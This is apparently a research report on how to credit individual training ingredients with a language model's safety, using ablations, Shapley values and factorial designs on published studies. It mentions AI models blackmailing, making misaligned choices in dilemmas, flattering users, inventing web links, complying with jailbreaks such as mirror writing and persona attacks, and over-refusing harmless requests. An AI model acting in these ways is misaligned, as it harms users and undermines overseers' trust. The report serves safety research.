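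| Training | Safe answers, average of three attacks | Safe answers, mirror writing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 43.9% | 6.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 90.2% | 90.5% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 81.6% | 59.5% |
| Both stages | 98.9% | 97.0% |

The 98.9% is the mean of the full recipe's scores on the three attacks, which were 99.9%, 97.0% and 99.8%.

The add-one-in effects are 46.3 points for fine-tuning and 37.7 for reinforcement learning. They sum to 84.0, which overstates the combined effect, since the two stages together gained 55.0 points and the baseline was only 56.1 points short of a perfect score. The leave-one-out effects are −17.3 points for fine-tuning and −8.7 for reinforcement learning. These losses sum to 26.0 points, which understates the combined effect by more than half.

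The interaction is 98.9 − 90.2 − 81.6 + 43.9 = −29.0 points. Most of this comes from the 100% ceiling, since even a perfect score with both stages would have given −27.9. The interaction is positive in log-odds. If each stage multiplied the odds of a safe answer by the same factor with or without the other, the model with both would score 98.1%, slightly below its actual 98.9%. The average therefore doesn't show that the two stages teach the same thing.

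The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide the 55.0 points exactly. Imagine adding the ingredients one at a time and crediting each with the change in the score when it arrives. An ingredient's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With two ingredients there are only two orders, so it is the average of what the ingredient adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

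fine-tuning: (46.3 + 17.3) / 2 = 31.8 points

reinforcement learning: (37.7 + 8.7) / 2 = 23.2 points

By this measure, fine-tuning gets 58% of the credit, but its lead comes entirely from mirror writing. On the other two attacks, the average was about 90% with fine-tuning alone and 93% with reinforcement learning alone. The Shapley values for those two attacks are about 17 points for fine-tuning and 20 for reinforcement learning, so testing only those attacks would have reversed the order of the stages.

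Weng and colleagues conclude that both stages, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, are "indispensable for achieving robust and comprehensive safety alignment". The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.1% to 9.8% without reinforcement learning and to 18.4% without fine-tuning. Whether both stages were indispensable depends on what counts as "robust", since either one alone kept more than 80% of answers safe, but this recipe needed both to reach 95%.

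Even with the higher threshold, "indispensable" is too strong. The reinforcement learning lasted only 40 steps, and a longer run without fine-tuning, or fine-tuning alone on more examples, might have done as well as the two stages together. Using both stages also did not guarantee success. When the researchers applied them to a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, with a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters, it gave safe answers to only 80.5% of the mirror-writing attacks. The ablation supports the claim that the two stages together worked better than either alone in the smaller model.

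### Documents about good and bad AI

Tice and colleagues ran their filtering experiment as part of a larger study that varied several ingredients at once. They used language models to write nearly 15 million documents about AI systems in situations like those in 2,671 of their test questions. The AI took the aligned action in some documents and the misaligned one in others, and each document explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The other 1,503 test questions had no matching documents.

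Before post-training, adding the misalignment documents raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the questions with matching documents, but made no difference on the others. The alignment documents lowered the rate sharply on both sets of questions. These results are stronger evidence that alignment documents help than that misalignment documents harm.

The researchers also trained a model with both filtering and alignment documents, which completes a two-by-two table. These are the misalignment rates before post-training, on the questions with matching documents:

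| | No added documents | Alignment documents throughout | Alignment documents in the last 1% of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

Filtering lowers the misalignment rate by 13.8 points without the documents and by 5.0 points when they are included throughout, so the two ingredients seem to overlap when measured in percentage points. The difference between these effects, the interaction, is 8.8 points, more than three times its standard error across prompts. But filtering cuts the odds of a misaligned choice by about half with or without the documents, and the interaction in log-odds is −0.25 with a standard error of about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero.

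When the documents come last, the effect reverses and the filtered model is more misaligned, but only by 1.9 points. After post-training, the difference is inconsistent. With a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that calls the model helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model is still more misaligned, at 12.4% against 9.4%. Without a system prompt, it is less misaligned, at 11.9% against 15.2%.

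A much larger reversal involves the misalignment documents. All the models went through the same post-training, with supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. These are the misalignment rates for models without filtering, on the questions with matching documents:

| Added documents | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, "helpful, honest, and harmless" |
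|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned AI, last 1% | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Aligned AI, midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Aligned AI, last 1% | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

Including documents about misaligned AI throughout training made the model 6.1 points worse before post-training and 12.6 points better after it, with the system prompt. Ablating these documents would therefore support opposite policies depending on whether the model was tested before or after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, the exposure has to be long or early, because the same kind of document had no such benefit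 when it was introduced late.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers ran each recipe only once because they could not afford other seeds. The error bars cover only variation between versions of the prompt. The unfiltered baseline and the models with late documents also share one pretraining run, while the model with misalignment documents throughout comes from another. Its surprising result could therefore be partly due to chance differences between the two runs.

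The baseline was also the most likely of the models to choose an option for its position rather than its content. A model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50% once the researchers averaged over both orders, so this bias pulls the baseline's misalignment rate up towards 50%. That could make the baseline look more misaligned than the others for a reason unrelated to values.

The capability scores suggest how large the differences between single runs can be. On average across seven benchmarks, the baseline scored 49%, the model with alignment documents throughout 45%, and the models with late documents 47%. The researchers describe this as a minor cost. The individual benchmarks are more erratic:

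| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Unfiltered, with alignment documents | Filtered | Filtered, with alignment documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 85% | 74% | 83% | 84% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 66% | 55% | 65% | 66% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35% | 30% | 35% | 24% |

Taken literally, the scores mean that alignment documents lower science and physical reasoning by 11 points each, but only when the training data also contains ordinary writing about AI, and that they lower mathematics more when the data doesn't contain such writing. It is hard to think of a mechanism for this, so chance seems a better explanation, perhaps through the order of the training data, which the researchers reshuffled for the models that had alignment documents throughout training. An interaction is calculated from four scores, so it includes the errors in all four. If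 scores vary between runs of one recipe with a standard deviation of 4 points, an interaction from four single runs has a standard error of 8 points.

The alignment documents lowered misalignment by 20 to 36 points when they appeared throughout, with or without post-training. That effect is too consistent to dismiss. The reversal for misalignment documents needs to be replicated in a second pretraining run before anyone bases a policy on it.

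### Does late insertion work?

Late insertion takes little compute because a developer can try it on an existing model. The models with documents only in midtraining were trained on about 500 million tokens of them, less than a tenth of the amount used for the models with documents throughout. The models in the "last 1%" rows were also trained on about 500 million tokens of documents, but in a short extra stage after midtraining.

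Tice and colleagues conclude that inserting documents late captures most of the benefit. Before post-training, late insertion did even better than early insertion. After post-training, the benefit depended on the stage and the prompt. With the system prompt, adding documents in midtraining produced 81% of the improvement from adding them throughout training, but without the prompt it produced only 49%. Adding them in the final stage produced nearly 100% with the prompt and 91% without it.

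Minder and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about values. Comments improved their models' choices in dilemmas only when added early and followed by matching post-training. Sam and colleagues found that the safest time to start was often partway through pretraining.

The two findings on dilemmas may both be correct, because the added texts were so different. Tice and colleagues' documents describe what an AI chooses in dilemmas much like the test questions. Minder and colleagues used brief comments on ordinary web pages, and their test dilemmas were nothing like the training text. A model may be able to learn late in training what an AI does in a familiar kind of situation, but need much longer to absorb a general outlook that it can apply elsewhere. Late documents also worked on questions that had no matching documents, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But the same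 language model had written the questions with and without matching documents, in the same format and about similar risks.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) provides some evidence that showing differs from describing. Its experiments use an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of seven rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. One model, GLM-4.5-Air, was midtrained on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned on perfect demonstrations of five of the rules.

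On those five rules, midtraining made no difference, because the control model had learned them just as well from fine-tuning alone. Midtraining was redundant here, and an ablation that tested only these rules would have made it look useless. On the other two rules, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53%. That gain shrank when the researchers replaced the midtraining text's examples of the two rules with general descriptions.

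The effect of midtraining also depends on whether the fine-tuning data favor one motive over another. In another experiment, the answer in every fine-tuning example was both the cheapest and the one the charter required, so the examples fit either a motive to save money or a motive to follow the charter. When the two motives later conflicted, the model with charter midtraining followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required lowered that rate to 13%. In conversation, both versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the models only about their principles would not have revealed the change.

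The effect also depends on the post-training method. In a different model, charter midtraining raised compliance by 34 points over the control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning on the same kind of ambiguous task without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues note that their methods may not match those of leading companies. They also used an artificial world so that nothing the models learned in pretraining could interfere, whereas a real model would already know a great deal about honesty or harm.

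Later training doesn't always erase what midtraining taught. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that training for helpfulness significantly weakened the concern for animals that an 8-billion-parameter model had acquired in midtraining, while training on code preserved it. Similarly, the misalignment rates of Tice and colleagues' models barely changed during further training on multiple-choice questions and programming. But fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips made all the models broadly misaligned, including the one trained on alignment documents.

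Training on the same data early or late may also have different effects. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) divided a fixed amount of post-training data between pretraining and a dedicated later stage. Moving more of the data into pretraining worsened the model's fit immediately after post-training, but the model retained more of what it had learned when it was trained further. The best division put some of the data in each stage. A researcher who tested the model only immediately after post-training would wrongly conclude that the data used in pretraining had been wasted.

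Researchers could check whether the type of text explains the disagreement about timing by making four versions of one model, with either the comments or the documents inserted either early or late. Running both tests on all four versions would show whether the effect of timing depends on the type of text. At present, the claim that late insertion works is limited to particular documents, tests and post-training.

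### Bricks and mortar

If an ingredient's effect depends on the rest of the recipe, it is unclear what it means to say that the ingredient is responsible for 58% of a model's safety. Geneticists had the same argument about nature and nurture. Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, compares two ways for two men to build a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But when one man only prepares mortar for his partner, who does all the bricklaying, comparing the amounts of the two materials is a senseless way to measure what each man contributed. Likewise, it makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

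The argument runs roughly like this:

- A cause's share of an outcome is well defined only if its contribution stays the same whatever the other causes are doing.
- When causes interact, the contribution changes with the other causes.
- Genes and environment generally interact.
- An individual's height or health therefore has no genetic share and environmental share.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the problem by dividing up the variation in a population. Lewontin replied that this answers a different question, and that the answer holds only for the population they studied. Suppose two strains of a plant grow equally well on average, but one does better in the cold and the other in the heat. Strain will seem to matter a great deal in a cold region, but not at all when growth is averaged across all temperatures. Geneticists need the outcome for every combination of genes and environment, a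 table he calls the norm of reaction. The exception is when the effects of genes and environment simply add up, because the strains then differ by the same amount in every environment.

The same problem affects comparisons between finished language models. Suppose A and B are redundant, as in the second row of the first table. A would seem to explain almost none of the differences in safety in a survey of models that nearly all had B in their training, but it would seem very important in a survey of models that mostly lacked B. Human geneticists can't raise the same person in several environments, but researchers who train models can fill in the whole table by training a model with each combination of A and B.

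Defenders of Shapley values can accept most of this. Each difference that goes into the average is a valid comparison between two recipes, and only the weights are a matter of convention. Fakhar and Hilgetag set out the convention's attractive properties. Interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and the values add up to the performance of the whole. With one more condition, about combining scores from several tests, the Shapley value is the only division that meets all these conditions, and Kaufman and colleagues call it the "unique fair measure" of a part's contribution. It can also correct serious mistakes, as in the *Space Invaders* network, where the unit that seemed unimportant when disabled alone had the highest Shapley value. Medical researchers also use the method on patients, as in *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor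 deficits in stroke*, which divides the brain into 150 areas and a remainder.

The choice of weights still needs to be justified. *Diversity and its causes* discusses a similar choice in genetics, where the standard population could be a uniform mixture, one that suits the researcher's interests, or the one that history produced. With two ingredients, the Shapley value for one gives equal weight to recipes with and without the other. A developer who will never release a model without safety examples has little reason to give half the weight to recipes that lack them.

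Shapley values also hide what developers most need to know, which is how dropping an ingredient would change the result. In the first table, A and B get 20 points each whether they are independent, redundant or jointly necessary. A developer could safely drop one of the two redundant ingredients, but dropping one of the jointly necessary ones would lose the whole gain. In Kaufman and colleagues' formula for yeast, *RAD18* has a Shapley value of 0.425, although removing it reduces survival to zero. When the alignment documents come last in Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering gets about 6 points of credit, even though removing it from the full recipe improved the score.

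Lewontin's objection therefore shows that a Shapley value should not be read as the amount of safety an ingredient really produced. The values can still serve as a summary, for example to decide which of many ingredients to study first or how to divide a payment among data suppliers. With only two or three ingredients, there is little need for a summary because the full table is short enough to print.

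### The cost of every combination

With n ingredients, the full table has 2ⁿ recipes, so five ingredients need 32 training runs and ten need 1,024. Tice and colleagues needed 20,000 processor-hours for each run and assume a price of $1.75 an hour. At those rates, 32 runs, with one seed for each recipe, would take 640,000 hours and cost $1.12 million.

A leave-one-out study of five ingredients needs only six runs. Adding the baseline and the five single-ingredient recipes brings the total to 12 runs, or 240,000 hours. If an ingredient's leave-one-out and add-one-in effects differ by more than chance would explain, it interacts with at least one other ingredient, but these runs don't show which. They can also miss interactions that cancel each other out.

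Kaufman and colleagues reduced the number of experiments needed by predicting some of the results. They had measured 21 of the 32 combinations of the five yeast genes and used a statistical model to estimate the other 11. The model explained about 80% of the variance in measured combinations that they had held back to test it. In a study of worms with different combinations of eight neuron pairs disabled, they had data on only 31 of the 256 combinations. This approach assumes that the missing combinations follow the same patterns as the measured ones, so it could easily miss an effect that appears in only one missing combination.

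In a fractional factorial design, researchers choose in advance which combinations of ingredients to run. A half-fraction for five ingredients uses the 16 recipes that contain an odd number of them (one, three or all five). Each ingredient is present in eight runs and absent from eight, and within each group of eight, every other ingredient is present in four runs and absent from four. The difference between the two groups' average results estimates the ingredient's main effect, which is its average effect across combinations of the other ingredients.

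The design uses compute efficiently because every run contributes to every estimate. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, each main effect has a standard error of 2.0. Dividing 16 runs equally among the six recipes of a leave-one-out study would give a standard error of about 3.5 for each effect. However, a main effect differs from a leave-one-out effect, which measures only the change from removing an ingredient from the full recipe.

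With 16 runs, researchers can estimate the overall average, five main effects and ten pairwise interactions, but only if interactions among three or more ingredients are negligible. Those 16 estimates use up all the data, so the runs provide no separate measure of chance variation. Researchers would have to repeat some runs or estimate that variation from earlier experiments.

Smaller fractions are riskier. Suppose a team studies three ingredients with four runs: A only, B only, C only and all three. C does nothing, and A and B are redundant, as in the first table. The scores are 80, 80, 40 and 80, and the estimated effect of C is:

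(40 + 80) / 2 − (80 + 80) / 2 = −20 points

C is useless but appears to do serious harm. If the benefit instead required both A and B, the scores would be 40, 40, 40 and 80, and C would appear to help by 20 points. This design mixes the effect of C with the interaction between A and B, and no analysis of the four scores can separate them. Interactions this strong are possible in safety training because several data sets often teach the same behaviour. A team should therefore test only a small fraction of the combinations when it already has evidence that the ingredients act independently.

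Sharing the early stages of training can save even more compute. If only one of five ingredients belongs to pretraining, two pretraining runs can each branch into 16 versions. Pretraining accounts for about 90% of the tokens in Tice and colleagues' recipe, so if compute is proportional to tokens, all 32 recipes would take roughly 100,000 hours instead of 640,000. The comparisons among the four later ingredients would be nearly as good as with separate runs, apart from any peculiarities of the two pretrained models. But we would still have only one pair of pretraining runs for estimating the effect of the pretraining ingredient, regardless of the number of branches.

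## Standards for crediting an ingredient

Very few laboratories can afford to train a model on every combination of ingredients, so most claims about what makes a model safe rest on a few training runs. Whether that is enough depends on the claim. This report proposes the ladder below, which is not an established standard. It lists five claims researchers make about an ingredient X and the minimum evidence each one needs.

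| Claim | Least evidence | What this rules out | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Difference:** these two models differ. | One model of each kind; the same prompts, scoring rule and session; a paired test across prompts | Luck in the prompts or the sampled answers; a change in the grader | Luck in training |
| **2. Contribution:** removing X from this recipe worsens measure M. | At least three runs with X and three without, repeated from the stage where X enters; runs without an equal amount of random data; an interval based on variation between runs | Luck in training; the loss of data in general | X helps with everything, or only makes the model more cautious |
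| **3. Specificity:** X affects safety specifically, not general performance. | Several doses of X; tests of capability and over-refusal that are as sensitive to random data loss as M is | The loss of one known shared resource; a change in caution | A shared resource that nobody measured |
| **4. Separability:** X and Y work through separable mechanisms. | Repeated runs with X, Y, both and neither, showing a reversed association; tests that disable each suspected mechanism in the finished model | One resource or one trait behind both scores | Parts that both behaviours share but nobody found |
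| **5. Generality:** X would make models safe in other recipes. | Runs with and without X in several recipes that differ in base model, size and later training; a correct prediction for a new recipe | A peculiarity of one recipe | Recipes unlike any of those tested |

Each claim also needs the evidence for the claims above it, except generality, which needs only the evidence for contribution. Researchers could show that an ingredient helps in ten training recipes without knowing whether its effect is specific to safety.

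### What the evidence looks like

Researchers can establish a difference with little testing, especially if they use the same prompts for both models. Suppose one model complies with 100 of 500 harmful requests and another with 130. If the two samples were independent, the 6-point gap would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. But if both models received the same requests and both complied with 90 of them, they disagree on only 50. The first model alone complied with 10 of those, and the second alone with 40. The standard error is then 1.4 points.

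The number of runs needed to credit an ingredient depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. If the standard deviation is 4 points, three runs with the ingredient and three without can detect a gap of about 9 points, while detecting a gap of 5 points requires seven of each. A single run of each may be enough if the gap is several times larger than the standard deviation between runs of similar recipes.

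A test by Rosser and Lee shows why researchers should also remove data at random. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless conversations, and 18.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. Removing the 6,000 that another language model judged most likely to have caused the misalignment, nearly all of them financial advice, lowered it to zero. Without the random removal for comparison, even a useless way of choosing examples would have seemed to eliminate about a quarter of the misaligned answers.

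Rosser and Lee then used the same control on Olmo 3. They fine-tuned the midtrained 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of its fine-tuning data, and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. For most behaviours, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples included a statement that someone's feelings were valid, yet removing the top 10% for that behaviour didn't make the model say so less often.

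Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that ranked highest for refusal reduced it. A model trained only on coding problems did not refuse, but a model trained on those problems plus the top-ranked examples did. The removal and addition results therefore agree, which is better evidence than either alone.

To show that an ingredient improves safety specifically, the interval around the change in capability has to exclude any loss that would matter. A capability change that isn't statistically significant is not enough. Researchers should also test directly whether the changes in safety and capability differ, and they need to check whether the ingredient only made the model more cautious. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents for safety, helpfulness or both in sequence. The resulting agents all lay near a single straight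 line, along which safety rose as helpfulness fell (R² = 0.77). An ingredient that only moves a model toward the safer end of such a line has made it more cautious. An ingredient that improves safety specifically should move the model off the line.

Retraining alone can't show that two ingredients work separately, because the behaviours they produce can rely unequally on the same parts of the network. Researchers also have to intervene inside the network. OpenAI did this in studying emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave broadly. Its researchers found a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger when the misbehaviour appeared, and they could make the model more or less aligned by weakening or strengthening that pattern. To show that two ingredients work separately, a team would need to find two such patterns, each of which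 controls one behaviour without affecting the other.

Generality is the hardest to establish because the recipes themselves become the sample. Suppose that removing X raises attack success by 4, 9 and 14 points in three recipes, which gives a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 5. The 95% prediction interval for a fourth recipe is

9 ± 4.30 × 5 × √(1 + 1/3), or about −16 to 34 points

so the ingredient could easily turn out to be harmful there, although it helped in all three. Recipes can also differ in ways that seem minor. When Szablewski and colleagues generated the training data for one of their quirks by a different method, the order of the training methods changed, from those that left the quirk easiest to detect to those that left it hardest.

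### Verdicts on published experiments

The next table applies the ladder to experiments from earlier sections. Quotation marks show the researchers' own words. "At most" means the claim also depends on variation between runs, which may be larger than the published comparison suggests.

| Experiment | Claim | Level reached | Cheapest next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and Conmy, boxed answers | A sentence about boxes spreads the habit beyond mathematics | Contribution | The same data on a second base model |
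| *HyperSafe* | Three groups of data are "dispensable for safety" | Difference | One run without all three groups |
| Kutasov and colleagues, response rewrite | The rewrite reduces misalignment 19-fold | Contribution, given the size of the effect | A rewrite for clarity only, without the constitution |
| Kutasov and colleagues, cause of blackmail | Gaps in safety training were "largely responsible" | Difference | No training: test saved models from each original stage |
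| Google DeepMind, role-play | Role-play in Gemini's answers passed on the blackmail | At most contribution | Replace the answers to 540 random prompts |
| Wang, Ren and colleagues, *SafeMCP* | The all-or-nothing reward made the filter overcautious | Difference | No training: adjust the filter's threshold until usefulness matches |
| Singh | Rewarding moral reasoning protects against persona attacks | At most contribution | A consistent reward for something unrelated to morality |
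| Minder and colleagues | "Value alignment is determined by pretraining" | Difference for early comments, contribution for safety examples | A second pretraining run with early comments |
| Keluskar and colleagues | Weakening refusals isolates what safety training contributed | Difference | No training: measure refusals in all eight models |
| Sam and colleagues | Safety data often works best from partway through pretraining | Difference | A second run for two of the starting times |
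| Weng and colleagues | Both training stages are "indispensable" | At most contribution | Longer reinforcement learning without fine-tuning |
| Tice and colleagues, filtering | Writing about AI makes models less aligned | Difference | A second run of both recipes |
| Tice and colleagues, timing | Late insertion captures most of the benefit | Difference | Repeat the short final stage with new seeds |

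None of these experiments shows that the effect is specific to the removed ingredient, mainly because hardly any compared removing it with removing an equal amount of other data. But three of the next steps need no training, and several others require repeating only a short training stage.

### Goodfire's study of preference data

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) went beyond removing an ingredient and tried to predict what a set of preference data would change in a model before training on it. They used Dolci, the public data used for Olmo 3's preference training, which has about 260,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

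The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on Olmo's supervised data. They trained a sparse autoencoder to describe the model's activity as about 65,000 features, and sorted these into 814 groups that tended to be active together. They then ran the preference data through the model and recorded which features were active in each answer. They sorted the pairs of answers into 512 topics without using the preferences, which would have made the next step circular. Finally, they checked within each topic whether a group of features was more common in the preferred answers than elsewhere in the data.

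Each result is a prediction about how training will change the model's answers. For example, if features for refusal are more common in the rejected answers on some topic, preference training should make refusals rarer there. The researchers tested these predictions by training the model and comparing its answers before and after. Across the whole data set, the predicted shifts explained 90% of the variation in the actual shifts (R² = 0.9). A second method, which predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%.

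These figures come from the Llama model, not Olmo 3. The researchers also measured the shifts on prompts from the preference data, so the figures don't show how well the method would predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts. And the method predicts which features will become more common, not how many more harmful requests a model will comply with.

One prediction was that the data would weaken refusals. Goodfire's shorter account, *Predictive Data Debugging*, describes a prompt that sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. Ettinger and colleagues had taken preferred answers from a large model and rejected ones from a small model, so a pair like this could arise whenever only the small model refused.

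To repair the data, Bhalla and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated harmful from harmless prompts, and used it to score how much each answer resembled a refusal. They then removed the 5% of pairs, about 13,000, in which the rejected answer looked most like a refusal compared with the preferred one. Another repair, called reward shaping, kept all the pairs but changed the loss for each one:

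loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

Here Δ is how much more the model favours the preferred answer than it did before this stage, β is a constant, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers made λ negative. When the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses, s⁺ − s⁻ is also negative, so the added term is positive. This lowers the loss, and the model learns less from the pair. When the preferred answer is the refusal, the added term is negative and the model learns more.

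The researchers tested both repairs on four models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model used a different set of preference data.

| Model | Measure | Before preference training | After | After, 5% of pairs removed | After, reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7% | 21.7% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.8% | 98.8% | 96.0% | 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
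| | Harmless requests answered | 89.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% | 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0% | 14.3% | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 90.0% | 100.0% | 97.6% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4% | 19.7% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 88.4% | 97.6% | 94.0% | 85.6% |

Neither repair reduced capability much. Olmo 3 7B's average accuracy on 17 reasoning and mathematics tests rose from 54.1% to 62.9% with ordinary preference training, and was 63.3% with the filtered data.

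### How strong is the result?

Bhalla and colleagues report no repeated seeds and no run that removed a random 5% of the pairs. For the two smaller models, they tried several settings and reported the best, which exaggerates the benefit somewhat. They tried only one setting of each repair on the two larger models, where filtering helped more, so picking the best setting can't be the main explanation for its benefit.

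The lack of a random-removal control probably doesn't matter much either. Removing a random 5% of the pairs should produce a model close to the one trained on all of them. Instead, the filtered models gave fewer harmful answers than the same models did before preference training, although the difference was negligible for the smaller Llama model.

Variation between seeds is a bigger concern. Chang and colleagues' results for small models suggest that, when only post-training differs, a gap between two single runs has to exceed about 6 points to be significant. Filtering lowered the rate of harmful answers by 6.1 to 14.7 points, which exceeds this rough threshold in all four models. The original increase from preference training in Olmo 3 7B was only 1.2 points, which is below it. The evidence that the filtered-out pairs made the model less safe is therefore stronger than the evidence that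 preference training as a whole did.

This is possible because the data also contained pairs that trained the opposite behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, an earlier study of OLMo 2, found one cluster of harmful prompts where the preferred answers complied and another where they refused. When the effects of the two kinds of pairs nearly cancel out, removing the whole stage makes the data look almost harmless.

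The OLMo 2 study also included random removals. It examined harmful requests with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, that the model had refused before preference training. Removing the 30,000 pairs, out of 378,000, that seemed most responsible for the harmful answers reduced those answers by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs reduced harmful answers by 78% but slightly lowered mathematics performance. Together with the results for four models, this is enough to establish contribution, meaning that removing these pairs makes the models comply with fewer harmful requests.

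The filtering result doesn't show that the effect is specific to harmful requests, because the filtered models also answered fewer harmless requests than the unfiltered ones. Filtering may have made them more cautious in general. Reward shaping had the lowest rates of harmful answers, but after it Olmo 3 7B refused almost a fifth of harmless requests, twice as many as before preference training.

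The filtered models compare more favorably with the models before preference training. They gave no more harmful answers and answered more harmless requests, by 3.6 points in Olmo 3 7B and 5.6 to 7.6 points in the others. Caution alone can't produce both results. But general competence also improved at this stage and could have helped the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Researchers could test for specificity without any training by strengthening the refusal direction in the unfiltered model until it answers 93.2% of harmless requests, as the filtered model does. If the unfiltered model still gives more harmful answers than the filtered one, filtering improved something besides caution.

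Whether a training stage appears to improve safety also depends on the measure. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on prompts that included examples of an assistant complying with requests. Adding harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with a harmful request before preference training, but had less influence afterwards. Preference training therefore made the model more robust on this test, even though it made the model less safe on standard tests.

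### What prediction and repair add to removal

Predicting a change before training prevents researchers from choosing a measure after seeing which scores moved. It can also reveal changes that nobody would have tested for. Bhalla and colleagues found a cluster of prompts for crude fan fiction in which fish die from the smell of characters passing gas, where the preferred answers contained the scenes and the rejected ones were refusals. They also found that the preference data favored flattering replies to nonsensical physics questions, although scores on general tests of flattery barely changed after training.

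But a correct prediction doesn't show that the researchers have found the cause. In four narrow cases, the predicted behaviour increased after training, but removing or discounting the suspected examples hardly helped. On 100 prompts about sensitive topics, the number of invented web links rose from 37 to 412. Removing all 9,732 pairs whose preferred answer contained a link lowered the number only to 354, undoing about 15% of the increase. Removing the fan fiction cluster didn't reduce the related behaviour, whose score rose from 3.26 to 3.87 with the full data and to 3.91 without the cluster.

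The model must have learned these behaviours partly from other examples. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) found something similar when it asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a sauce. Olmo chose pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training. Across 26 product categories, a search of the 260,000 preference pairs found only three preferred answers that recommended the brand Olmo came to favour, so an ablation would have had almost no such examples to remove.

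An accurate prediction can also misidentify what training changed. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted from the data alone how preference training would shift the values of Olmo 3 7B, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual shifts. Safety-related values weakened during this training. A general drop in refusals could produce much of the same pattern, so the correlation doesn't show that the model learned new values.

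Repair is therefore the more important test, but the two kinds of repair support different conclusions. Filtering removes the examples suspected of causing a behaviour. If the behaviour then disappears, and removing random examples has no such effect, the filtered examples contributed to it. Reward shaping trains against the behaviour, which could suppress it whatever its cause. In Olmo 3 7B, reward shaping reduced the rate from 13.2% to 1.4%, which is a useful engineering result, but the smaller reduction from filtering, to 5.8%, is better evidence about the data.

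Bhalla and colleagues tested their repairs on a problem with a known source. They rewrote about 5% of the training answers to mention goblins, and the model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. All four repairs they tried reduced these mentions. This kind of test shows that a method can work, but planted examples are easier to find and remove than a habit spread across the data.

Goodfire says it can trace behaviours "back to the responsible data". Ai2 (2026), the institute that made Olmo, credits Goodfire only with tracing "part of the regression" in safety. The failed repairs support Ai2's more cautious claim.

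### The objection from cost

Pretraining a frontier model three times for each recipe may cost too much. Even for post-training, *Fixing It in Post* reports that rigorous comparisons of data sets are "largely absent" because they require so much computing power.

The objection is mostly right for pretraining ingredients, and claims about them at frontier scale will usually have to stay at the level of difference. A stronger claim still needs the same evidence, so a developer who lacks it should make the weaker claim. A developer who has trained each recipe once can report that the two models differ and say that nobody knows how much another seed would change the result.

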